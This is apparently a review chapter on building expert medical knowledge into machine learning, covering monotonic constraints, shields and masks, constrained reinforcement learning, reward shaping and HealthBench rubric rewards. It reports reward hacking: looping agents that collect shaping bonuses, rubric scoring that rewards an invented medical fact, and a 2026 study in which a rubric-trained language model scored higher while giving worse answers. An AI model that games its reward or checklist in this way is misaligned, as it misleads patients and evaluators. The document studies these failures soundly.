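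*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) proposes using advice to seed a learner with estimates of how promising each situation is, without recording which action the adviser took. A learner that starts by copying advice tends to repeat its mistakes and has to unlearn them later. The program first trains a policy to imitate the advice, then runs that policy and measures the rewards that follow from each situation. The learner begins with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a, where V(o) is the estimated future reward from observation o and Q(o, a) is the learner's estimate of the future reward from taking action a there. All actions in a situation therefore start out equal, and the learner prefers one only after experience shows that it leads to higher rewards.

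In the fluids example, a learner seeded this way would start by rating stable pressure and clear lungs as a good state. It would not initially favour 250 ml or a litre, so it would avoid a doctor's bad habit but also lack the doctor's caution about heart failure.

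## Limiting what a model may learn and what a policy may do

Putting knowledge into a starting policy doesn't guarantee that it will survive training, because the learner is free to change the policy. A doctor who wants the caution about heart failure to last must limit either how the learned function's output may respond to a change in an input or which actions the policy may take in particular states.

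### Models that fit equally well and behave differently

The most common limit on shape is *monotonicity*. A function f is non-decreasing in a feature xₖ if raising xₖ, with every other feature held fixed, never lowers the output. In symbols, f(xₖ′, x₋ₖ) ≥ f(xₖ, x₋ₖ) whenever xₖ′ ≥ xₖ, where x₋ₖ stands for all the other features. For a non-increasing function, f(xₖ′, x₋ₖ) ≤ f(xₖ, x₋ₖ) under the same condition.

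Even when trained on many patients, a model often fails to learn the right direction for each feature on its own. The cause is *underspecification*, which means that many models fit the data equally well but behave differently. Suppose two grades, p and s, describe a tumour and are equal in every recorded patient. One model scores the risk as 0.5p + 0.5s and another as 2p − s. Both give every recorded patient the same score, so no test on those records can separate them. For a new patient with p = 3 and s = 4, the first model's score is 3.5 and the second's is 2. Both models give a patient with two 3s a score of 3, so the second treats the worse tumour as a smaller risk.

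D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem across many uses of machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a Stanford study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) examined it in cancer care and tried to fix it with clinicians' knowledge. They used the records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 to predict from 23 features whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, as about three quarters were.

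To decide which directions of effect the model should respect, the team surveyed five clinicians, asking what an increase in each feature would do to a patient's chance of survival if nothing else changed. When a majority agreed that the effect always went one way, the team discussed the feature with its main clinical collaborator before adopting it. Nine features passed, and a higher value of any of them should never improve survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look. The team had considered taking the directions from published research, but judged that this would be slow and that much of what clinicians know is poorly documented.

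They then trained two versions of the same XGBoost model, with and without the nine constraints. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, explains that XGBoost enforces a direction by restricting which splits a tree may make and bounding the values at its leaves. If a split on cancer stage would predict better survival for the later-stage branch, the program rejects it, and the bounds keep splits further down the tree from reversing the order. Because every tree follows the direction, their sum does too. The constraint is therefore hard, meaning that no patient can get a prediction that breaks it.

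Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on 17,087 patients held back for testing. As stage, PSA or cell grade got worse, the constrained model's predictions only fell, while the unconstrained model's average predicted survival moved up and down, even though it had learned from more than 68,000 patients. This happened at common values of these features as well as rare ones, so a shortage of data was not the whole explanation.

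Both models could score 0.77 because AUC measures only the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who survived and one who died, that a model orders correctly. Two models can disagree about which patient is in more danger in 10% of these pairs and still have identical AUCs, if each is right in half of the pairs they disagree on. Vallon and colleagues measured how often the two models disagreed in this way, the average gap between their predicted probabilities, and the gap between the contributions the models attributed to each feature. All three differences shrank as the training set grew but levelled off above zero, so more data of the same kind apparently would not have eliminated them.

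They also varied the number of training patients from 100 to 8,000, drawing 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes. The constraints improved the AUC only with 100 or 200 patients, and with 300 or more the two models performed about equally well. In a sample of 100 or 200, a few unusual men can make a late stage look harmless, and the constraint stops the model from learning this.

To check whether the data would have tolerated any constraint, the team reversed all nine, forcing predicted survival to rise with age, stage and the rest. That model did significantly worse at every sample size. The data were therefore compatible with the clinicians' directions but not with the opposite ones. But reversing nine constraints at once, including the one on age, is a drastic test. A single wrong direction among eight right ones might well reduce accuracy too little for anyone to notice.

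Because the AUCs are equal, accuracy is also no reason to prefer the constrained model, so the case for it depends on the five clinicians being right. Most people would trust them that advanced cancer is worse than early cancer, but less obvious directions would need better support than a majority of five. The study covers one disease, and it excluded men who were alive at last contact but had less than ten years of follow-up, which may have skewed the sample.

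A constraint on a predictor also constrains a policy built from it. If a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the prediction can't fall as the disease worsens, then no patient can lose treatment by getting sicker. This monotonicity constraint doesn't ensure that the treatment helps.

### When the data contradict the experts

In the prostate study, most of the wrong turns looked like erratic wiggles, but data can also show a consistent trend in the wrong direction. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied 435 patients from a British bladder cancer trial, of whom 153 had a recurrence. They took seven expected directions of risk from published European risk systems. They then made each patient worse on one feature at a time, holding the others fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk of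 recurrence fell.

In the unconstrained model, the predicted risk fell in 74% of the tests on tumour stage and in 90% of those on carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease. With constraints it never fell, and the AUC was 0.723 against 0.718 without them, a difference well within what chance could produce. Calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, did not reveal the problem either. After a standard correction, the unconstrained model was almost perfectly calibrated but still had the direction of these effects reversed.

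Abbas and colleagues go too far in describing SHAP, a popular method for attributing a prediction to its features, as unable to detect the fault. Charts of how much each feature matters did hide it, but the signs of the SHAP values showed it clearly: for stage, the correlation between the feature's value and its contribution was −0.85 without constraints and +0.88 with them. To see this, someone would have had to look up stage specifically, because the usual charts show only the ten most important features and stage was not among them.

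This pattern was present in the trial data. Recurrence was less common at the stages that doctors consider worse. It occurred in 45.1% of 204 patients at the earliest stage, 28.4% of 183 at the next and 18.8% of 48 with carcinoma in situ alone. The likely reason is again that doctors treated the more dangerous cancers more aggressively, although the trial data couldn't show whether this was the cause.

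Suppose a model's only input is stage, and its predicted risk must never fall as stage worsens. In the data, the observed rate does fall, so the closest permitted fit by squared error is a flat line at the overall rate, 35.2%. The model therefore predicts the same risk at every stage, rather than a higher risk for advanced cancer. Much the same happened in the full model, where stage typically ranked 17th of 18 features in importance and carcinoma in situ came last. Abbas and colleagues say that the constraint "silences" these features, and they consider this safer than a reversed effect that would mislead a clinic with different treatment habits. That seems right, but a doctor who contributed the knowledge that stage matters might be surprised that it hardly affects the model's predictions.

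The experts' direction may also have been wrong for this outcome. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that in patients on long-term BCG, a treatment put directly into the bladder, the number of tumours and the rate of earlier recurrences predict another recurrence, while stage and grade predict progression and death. A worse cancer is therefore not necessarily more likely to recur. Experts who are asked for a direction need to be told the exact outcome and the treatment patients will receive.

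This doubt does not apply to the number of tumours. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors expect, but the unconstrained model lowered the predicted risk in about 20% of the tests that added tumours. Random error could easily cause this, because the study had 435 patients, which by the team's own calculation was enough data for only five or six predictors. A constraint on this feature corrects the model without contradicting the data.

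Constraints can make a model's predictions worse. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcies, using three programs for building boosted trees. On large datasets, the constraints typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.2%. On smaller ones with many constrained features, they lowered it by 2 to 3%, and a 3% loss would turn an AUC of 0.90 into about 0.87. In the prostate study, however, constraints helped when samples were small. A plausible explanation is that its constraints rested on more reliable knowledge. Few people doubt that older patients die sooner, whereas a long list of financial ratios probably includes some for which very low and very high values are both bad signs.

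### Prescribing a curve

Sometimes an expert knows the shape of a relationship as well as its direction. Engineers know, for example, that concrete gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of its age. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) presents a way to train a neural network to follow a curve like this.

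The *partial dependence* of a model h on a feature xₖ is its average output when that feature takes a chosen value and all the others stay as they are in the data:

PD(xₖ) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(xₖ, x₋ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)

For concrete, one sets the age of every sample to 7 days, averages the predicted strengths, then repeats this for 8 days and so on. The result is a curve of average strength against age. The expert supplies its form, φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁, and need not know the two constants, which the program estimates during training. The network then minimises

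(1 − λ) × (squared prediction error) + λ × (squared gap between PD and the expert's curve)

so the constraint is soft. The program alternates between adjusting the network to the curve and the curve's constants to the network.

The gap can be measured at the ages that occur in the data or at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, including ages with no data. In one test, Claes and colleagues trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and then tested the model on older samples as well. With evenly spaced points, it did nearly as well as when it had trained on all ages. With points taken from the data, it did somewhat better than an unconstrained network at the largest sample size, no better with fewer samples, and worse with very few. In a dataset on the acidity of lakes and rivers, evenly spaced points again did far better, and points taken from the data produced the worst models. An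 expert's curve is most useful where there are no observations, so the program has to apply it there.

Within the range of the data, constraining the network helped most when there were few samples. With 100 samples of concrete, the unconstrained network did as well as the constrained one. On one artificial problem, a constrained network trained on 50 examples matched an unconstrained one trained on 300.

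Claes and colleagues also tested what happens when the expert knowledge is wrong. They imagined an engineer who knows that strength keeps rising at a decreasing rate but thinks the curve is a square root rather than a logarithm. Within the range of ages used in training, the wrong curve removed the constrained network's advantage over the unconstrained one. Beyond 15 days, where the networks had no training data, the wrong curve helped almost as much as the right one, and its roughly correct shape predicted strength much better than the unconstrained network did.

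This is encouraging, but the error from a misspecified curve depends on how far one extrapolates. If a logarithmic curve and a square-root curve agree on the strength at day 1 and day 15, the gain in strength by day 28 is 1.2 times the gain by day 15 on the logarithmic curve and 1.5 times on the square-root curve. By day 365, the ratios are 2.2 and 6.3. An average over test samples can look good while the prediction for year-old concrete is dangerously high. The other misspecified curve, used on an artificial problem, was flexible enough to come close to the truth and did little harm anywhere.

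A partial dependence constraint also controls only the average prediction. Suppose a model's recommended dose, as heart failure worsens, rises by 200 ml for half the patients and falls by 200 ml for the other half. The average curve is flat, which satisfies the rule "the dose must not rise", but half the patients get a dangerous recommendation. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can cancel out opposite effects and suggest constraining the curves of individual cases instead. XGBoost's monotonicity constraint is better for a safety rule because it applies to every prediction.

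### Masks and shields

A monotone policy can still give a litre of fluid to everyone with heart failure, because a constant dose never rises. To rule out that dose, someone has to limit the actions the policy may take.

The simplest device is an *action mask*, a list of which actions the policy may take in each state. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) writes it as a function S(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. The masked policy is

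π′(a | s) = π(a | s) S(s, a) / Z

where π(a | s) is the original probability of the action and Z is the total probability of all the safe actions, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the mask forbids every action that the policy might take, a default policy takes over.

Suppose that, for a patient with heart failure, the learned policy gives nothing with probability 0.2, 250 ml with 0.3, 500 ml with 0.4 and a litre with 0.1. The doctor's limit of 250 ml forbids the two largest doses. The safe actions have a total probability of 0.5, so the masked policy gives nothing with probability 0.4 and 250 ml with 0.6.

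*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes a shield that offers the learner only safe actions from one that replaces an unsafe action after the learner selects it. If the second kind cuts every excessive dose to 250 ml, the patient in the example gets nothing with probability 0.2 and 250 ml with probability 0.8. Both designs enforce the same rule, but they can lead to different treatment. Replacing actions can also cause errors in training. If the program credits the result of 250 ml to the 500 ml that the learner selected, the learned policy will treat 500 ml as safe.

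A doctor can write a dose cap directly into a mask. Other dangers develop only over several steps, so a program has to compute the mask from a model of how the world responds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on small grid worlds, one of which has a slippery path beside lava. The software generates a model of the grid, calculates the lowest probability of ending up in the lava for every state and action, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001.

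If every move from a square next to the lava has a 2% chance of ending in the lava, stepping onto that square exposes the learner to a risk of at least 2%. A shield with a 1% threshold therefore blocks the step, even though the step itself is harmless. In this way, a shield can keep a learner some distance from a danger it has never encountered.

A fixed risk threshold fails when the learner is already in a dangerous state, because it then forbids every action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) instead compares each action with the safest one available and blocks any that are too much riskier. Medicine would usually need this version, since for a patient in septic shock no option, including doing nothing, is safe in absolute terms. To reduce computation, the method uses the time between decisions to assess only the states that could come next.

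A shield guarantees that the policy never takes an action the shield classes as unsafe, so patients' safety depends on that classification being right. If the model behind it is wrong, the shield may permit harmful actions, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that it may also discard the best ones. The learner can't discover that a forbidden action was a good one, because it never gets to try it. Nobody has an exact model of a patient like the one available for a grid world. Simple rules don't need such a model, but they can be too broad. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children excluded even the rare child who needed it.

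Making safety part of the reward instead gives no comparable guarantee. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) rewarded a simulated robot for obeying logical safety rules, and the robot satisfied them 95% of the time. That was better than the comparison methods achieved, but a dose cap that failed 5% of the time would be unacceptable.

### Limits on average harm

Many harms are impossible to forbid outright. Fluid sometimes collects in the lungs after a perfectly sensible dose, so a rule that it must never happen would leave no policy to choose from. The usual answer is a *constrained decision problem*, which allows a limited amount of harm:

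maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the harm or "cost" at that step, and E is the average over patients and chance. Suppose cₜ is 1 when fluid collects in the lungs and 0 otherwise, and this can happen at most once per patient. Then d = 0.01 allows, on average, one case per 100 patients. An expert may find this limit easier to set than a penalty, because a hospital can choose an acceptable complication rate without deciding how many good hours would offset one complication.

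The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the average complication rate. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare heart condition that makes an ordinary dose dangerous, a policy that gives everyone that dose harms all 100 of them and nobody else. The rate is exactly 0.01, so the policy satisfies the constraint, as would a policy that spread the same number of complications across all patients.

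Optimisation can even favour the first policy. Suppose the reward counts only hours of good blood pressure, and a lower dose would give each of the 100 patients two fewer such hours. Protecting them would lower the average reward, and the limit doesn't require it, so the policy that scores best under the formula harms all of them.

A separate limit for the group, E[c₁ + … + c_T | group] ≤ d, would catch this, because the rate within the group is 100%. But somebody has to know that the group exists, and the records have to identify its members. A cardiologist could point out the group and perhaps also supply a mask for these patients. Averaging over time causes a similar problem. If the limit is on the expected number of hours with low oxygen, a policy may leave some patients low on oxygen for hours as long as others stay far enough below the limit.

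### Several restrictions, some of them wrong

The learner must obey every limit described so far. But an expert may have several hunches about which actions are worth considering, without being sure of any. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving the learner all of these hunches and letting it test which ones help.

Each restriction Cₖ maps a state to a set of allowed actions. The expert can state a restriction as a rule, without listing the states. For example, a teacher can say that a student should only get problems with at most one new skill, and a programmer can turn this into a mask. The method creates one learner for each restriction, and the designer can add an unrestricted learner.

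The program picks the learner with the highest μ̂ + B, where μ̂ is the learner's average total reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and B is a bonus for learners that have had few runs. In the experiments, B = √(ln h) / √n, where h is the number of runs so far and n is how many of them this learner controlled. Suppose that after 100 runs learner 1 has controlled 60, with an average of 0.70, and learner 2 has controlled 10, with an average of 0.50. Their bonuses are 0.28 and 0.68, giving totals of 0.98 and 1.18. Learner 2 gets the next run despite its lower average, because ten runs are not enough to rule it out.

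The chosen learner acts for the whole run, and all the learners can use the resulting data. After the run, the program drops that learner only if its estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a better average, and a less restricted learner that allows all the same actions is still active. Because of the last condition, a mistaken elimination wastes time but never removes a good policy from consideration, and the program can never drop the unrestricted learner.

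Mu and colleagues proved that under this procedure, as the number of runs grows without limit, at least one learner whose restriction permits the best policy found by any learner will act more often than every learner whose restriction rules that policy out. The proof assumes that every learner eventually converges, and that those whose restrictions permit the best policy reach its level of performance. The guarantee is modest, because it applies only in the long run and does not limit how many poor runs come first. "Best" also means only the best that any of the learners found, so if every restriction is wrong and the designer includes no unrestricted learner, the procedure will settle on the least bad restriction.

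The experiments were more impressive than the theorem. In a simulated maths course with 51 possible problems, the restrictions were 13 different charts of which topics a student should master first. An unrestricted learner needed more than 20 times as many runs as the new method to reach 90% of the best observed result. Using only the tightest chart led to quick learning but a much lower final result, which is the usual effect of a hard limit that is wrong.

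The hardest test used a simulator of HIV treatment. The researchers learned good policies for three groups of simulated patients and used them to build seven candidate restrictions for a new group that responded differently. All seven were suboptimal, and the best choice was to have no restriction. The method still reached 90% of the best result in less than a fifth of the runs that an unrestricted learner needed, probably because the borrowed policies, though wrong for this group, produced more useful early experience than random treatment did. An earlier method that also switched between learners but never eliminated any took 27 times as long. With four possible treatments and seven poor candidates, it spent most of its time on options that it should have abandoned.

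These restrictions are meant to speed up learning and don't make it safe. While the program compares the learners, one may try an action that another's restriction forbids, and the unrestricted learner may try anything. A builder with a real safety rule must apply it to every learner, including the unrestricted one. The method also has to try out its candidates, which is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on patients.

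### Clinical limits and rare treatments in sepsis

Hospitals mostly have records to learn from. A program trained only on records may rate a treatment as excellent in a situation where nobody ever gave it, because no data contradict an optimistic estimate. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines limits based on medical knowledge with a guard against this error.

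The study used the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses a volume of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is higher when the patient's organs are working better. Two limits come from clinical guidance: oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour. These limits concern the patient's condition, not the dose, so a simple mask can't enforce them. The study instead includes them as costs in a constrained decision problem.

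The guard, called a "guardian" in the paper, estimates how densely the recorded cases cluster around each combination of patient state and treatment. The designers choose a cut-off so that a small share of the recorded combinations falls below it, and the guard classes anything sparser as unfamiliar. A further limit applies to visits to unfamiliar combinations. The guard covers states as well as treatments because a series of ordinary doses can gradually bring a patient into a condition with hardly any records. A program then searches for the best policy in a simulation that predicts each patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.

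Yan and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together:

| Policy | Recommendations close to the doctors' | Treatment increased when oxygen or urine output was low | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | under 0.01% | 2% | no usable estimate |
| Clinical limits only | under 0.01% | 50% | no usable estimate |
| Guard only | 57% | 37% | 2.3% |
| Both | 55% | 45% | 1.4% |
| Doctors' care | – | – | 6.3% |

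Clinical limits alone were not enough. The policy with only those limits responded to low oxygen or urine output more often than any other, but its fluid recommendations changed about 76 times as much from one step to the next as the doctors' did. It satisfied the experts' rules inside a simulation that no longer resembled real patients. The guard fixed most of this, and adding the clinical limits to it improved the results further.

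The estimated 78% fall in deaths compared with the doctors' care deserves much less confidence. It comes from running the policy in a simulation of the same kind as the one used to train it. The pandemic policies had the same weakness, since they were trained and evaluated with the same surrogate model. If doctors had reasons for their choices that the records omit, the simulation's estimates of treatment effects will be wrong, and the guard won't detect the error because these are familiar treatments in familiar states.

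The limits also applied to averages, so individual readings could still fall below them. In simulation, with both parts in place, the share of readings with oxygen below 92% fell by about half compared with the doctors' care, and the share with low urine output fell by about a fifth, but many readings remained below the limits. The guard's own limit is an average too. A group that makes up 1% of these patients would have about 189 stays and, at a complication rate of one in 100, about two recorded complications. That is too few to learn a limit from, so a doctor would have to supply one for that group.

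Rarity in the data also doesn't show that a treatment is dangerous. The guard accepts a bad habit if enough doctors share it and rejects a good treatment that few have tried. Yan and colleagues concede that it may prevent the discovery of new strategies, that one hospital system's habits may not suit another, and that its boundaries come from statistics that a clinician can't easily inspect. They contrast it with shields, which they consider impractical in medicine because nobody can correct a treatment in real time. That may be true for oxygen levels, but a cap on the dose for patients with heart failure requires no prediction, and software could check it before a nurse sees the recommendation.

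## Writing expert judgment into the reward

A dose cap rules out some treatments but doesn't rank the rest. The reward has to do that, and the outcome that matters most, whether the patient survives, is observed only once per stay. With a choice of four doses each hour, a 24-hour stay allows about 280 trillion dose sequences, and the learner gets a single number for the one the patient received.

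Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and is penalized when the bicycle falls over. The penalty doesn't show which movements caused the fall and which were helping. The program still learned to balance after about 500 falls, because falls are frequent. Survival and death give far less feedback, so builders ask experts to reward signs of progress along the way.

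### The bicycle that rode in circles

A badly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the program also had to ride to a goal. The researchers first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. According to the passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward whenever it moved towards the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

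Klassen gives a smaller example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back still has −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. The learner can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

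The bonus for recovering urine output in the fluids example has the same fault. If every recovery earns +1, a policy that lets urine output fall and then restores it four times earns +4, while one that keeps it normal all day earns nothing.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The expert supplies a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

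F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay. When γ is 1, later rewards count as much as immediate ones, and the bonus is the change in potential. If Φ is then 1 for normal urine output and 0 for low output, a recovery earns +1, but the fall before it earns −1.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along a path of three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

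[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a path of T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode ends, the sum over a full episode is −Φ(s₀), whichever path the episode took.

No policy can change the state it starts from, so the bonuses lower every policy's expected total by the same amount. If Φ(s₀) is 2, two policies that would have scored 14 and 11 now score 12 and 9, and their ranking stays the same.

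When γ is 1, the same sum gives a total bonus of Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 for a path that returns to its starting state s. When γ is below 1, such a loop can leave a small gain or loss, but later bonuses offset it, so the total bonus for the episode is still −Φ(s₀).

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all the rewards, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

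*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared the two kinds of bonus on small grids where a program must find its way to a goal that gives a reward of at most 1. One bonus rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for an increase. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Runs that hit the time limit had typically collected about 11 in bonuses by moving in loops. When the researchers used the same distances as a potential, the program's average success rate during training was about 90% on a grid with a wall and 45% on a grid with lava.

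Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. An engineer can watch a simulated robot, notice that it is going in circles and rewrite the bonus. But it would be harder to spot a policy that collects its bonus by letting patients get slightly worse and then better.

### What the guarantee leaves out

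Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the reward that the designer wrote, even if that reward is wrong. If a penalty of 5 for fluid in the lungs is too small, the best policy is too aggressive, and no choice of Φ will make it more cautious. For the same reason, a potential can't impose a lasting penalty on anything. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of squares next to the lava, and this had no detectable effect on success. The learner lost some reward when it stepped onto such a square but got it back when it left.

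The guarantee also doesn't cover how long learning takes. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies learners that estimate the future reward from each action in each state. It proves that adding the shaping bonus to the reward has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to every starting estimate for state s instead. Shaping is therefore a form of seeding, much like the 2026 method that began with the same estimate for every action in a situation, and a poor Φ gives poor starting estimates. Wiewiora warns that when the estimates start too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

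Even a perfect potential function Φ may not help, depending on the learner's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of every square on a 25-by-25 grid as the potential. The learner soon found the way to the goal when its starting estimates were 0, but when they were 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

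A plausible but poor Φ can also make training more dangerous. On one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the start and the goal. A potential based on the length of the shortest safe path, which goes through the gap, raised average success during training by 27 percentage points over no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, brought no clear improvement. With it, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in the lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

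These deaths happen because Φ must be 0 wherever an episode ends. Both potentials were −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal. Stepping into the lava also ended the episode, so it raised the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses still cancel, so dying is never the best policy, but a learner that has hardly ever reached the goal learns mostly from the immediate bonus.

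In the medical version, suppose a doctor assigns gravely ill patients a potential of −10, and Φ is 0 at the end of every stay. With γ at 1, the shaping then adds a bonus of +10 on the step when a gravely ill patient dies. In a simulator, this would only waste time. Making all the potentials positive reverses the problem, because every ending, including recovery, then brings a penalty.

Even the shortest-path potential sometimes hurt learning. On the grid with a wall, when the program could see only the 5-by-5 patch around it, 3 of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, which failed, and they do not identify the cause.

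### Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

Since a potential can't forbid anything, a builder might put an expert's prohibition into the true reward as a penalty. Suppose a doctor rules out giving a litre of fluid to patients with heart failure, and the builder subtracts 20 whenever the policy does so. For one of these patients, the learner estimates that 250 ml would bring 2 more hours of good blood pressure and a litre would bring 23. If each hour earns +1, the litre scores 23 − 20 = 3 and the smaller dose scores 2, so the learner gives the litre.

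A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, because a stay can gain at most 24 hours. But how large the penalty must be depends on the rest of the reward. If somebody later adds 10,000 for survival, and the learner estimates that a litre raises the chance of survival by 11 percentage points, the expected gain is 1,100. That exceeds the penalty, so the learner would choose the litre again. Confounding in the records could make that estimate too high.

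A rule that nobody should ever break therefore belongs in a mask, which applies whatever the reward. A penalty suits rules that experts would break for a good enough reason, such as the one against giving tetracycline to young children. The size of the penalty then depends on how good the reason must be, and MYCIN's experts were reluctant to supply that kind of number.

### Physicians' criteria as rewards

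Penalties and bonuses are now also used to train language models to answer health questions. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply. Nobody observes what happens to the person who asked, so the reward has to come from judging the reply itself.

The best-known collection of such judgments is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 as a test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. A language model grades each reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

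Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for another version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

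A reply that covers all four topics but invents a fact scores 14 out of 22, or 64%. A reply that invents nothing but covers only the reason for insulin and the advice on doses scores 9, or 41%. Most doctors would presumably forbid inventing medical facts, but under this scoring a model can make up for it by covering more topics.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, typically with two physicians judging the same reply on the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. These judgments covered only 34 criteria, which HealthBench's designers chose because physicians agreed they were important, so agreement on the other criteria could well be lower.

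Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing unusually strict or lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about 2.5 times the odds of a split verdict, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases might therefore make the reward somewhat more consistent, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained. The grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

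In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria work as a training reward. They trained a small language model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the three versions with criteria, a grading model read the whole list and gave each reply one rating.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
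| Reward: grader's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Reward: rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reward: machine-written criteria | 32.0% |
| Reward: physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Reward: machine-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Using the physicians' criteria raised the score by almost 11 points over a simple rating, but criteria that a language model derived from reference answers did just as well. Physicians may therefore not need to write the criteria themselves, because a good reference answer seems to contain much of the same knowledge.

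All of these scores come from the same kind of checklist that supplied the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. A higher score in such an experiment could mean that the model gives better answers or just that it is better at collecting points.

Doctors' scores are a reason for caution. Inspect Evals reports that physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 49%. But 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and a doctor who gives a short, correct answer will miss many of those points, so the gap may not mean that the doctors' replies were that much worse.

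### Higher scores and worse answers

Two studies from 2026 found that models can gain points while their answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with machine-written criteria. Three leading language models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

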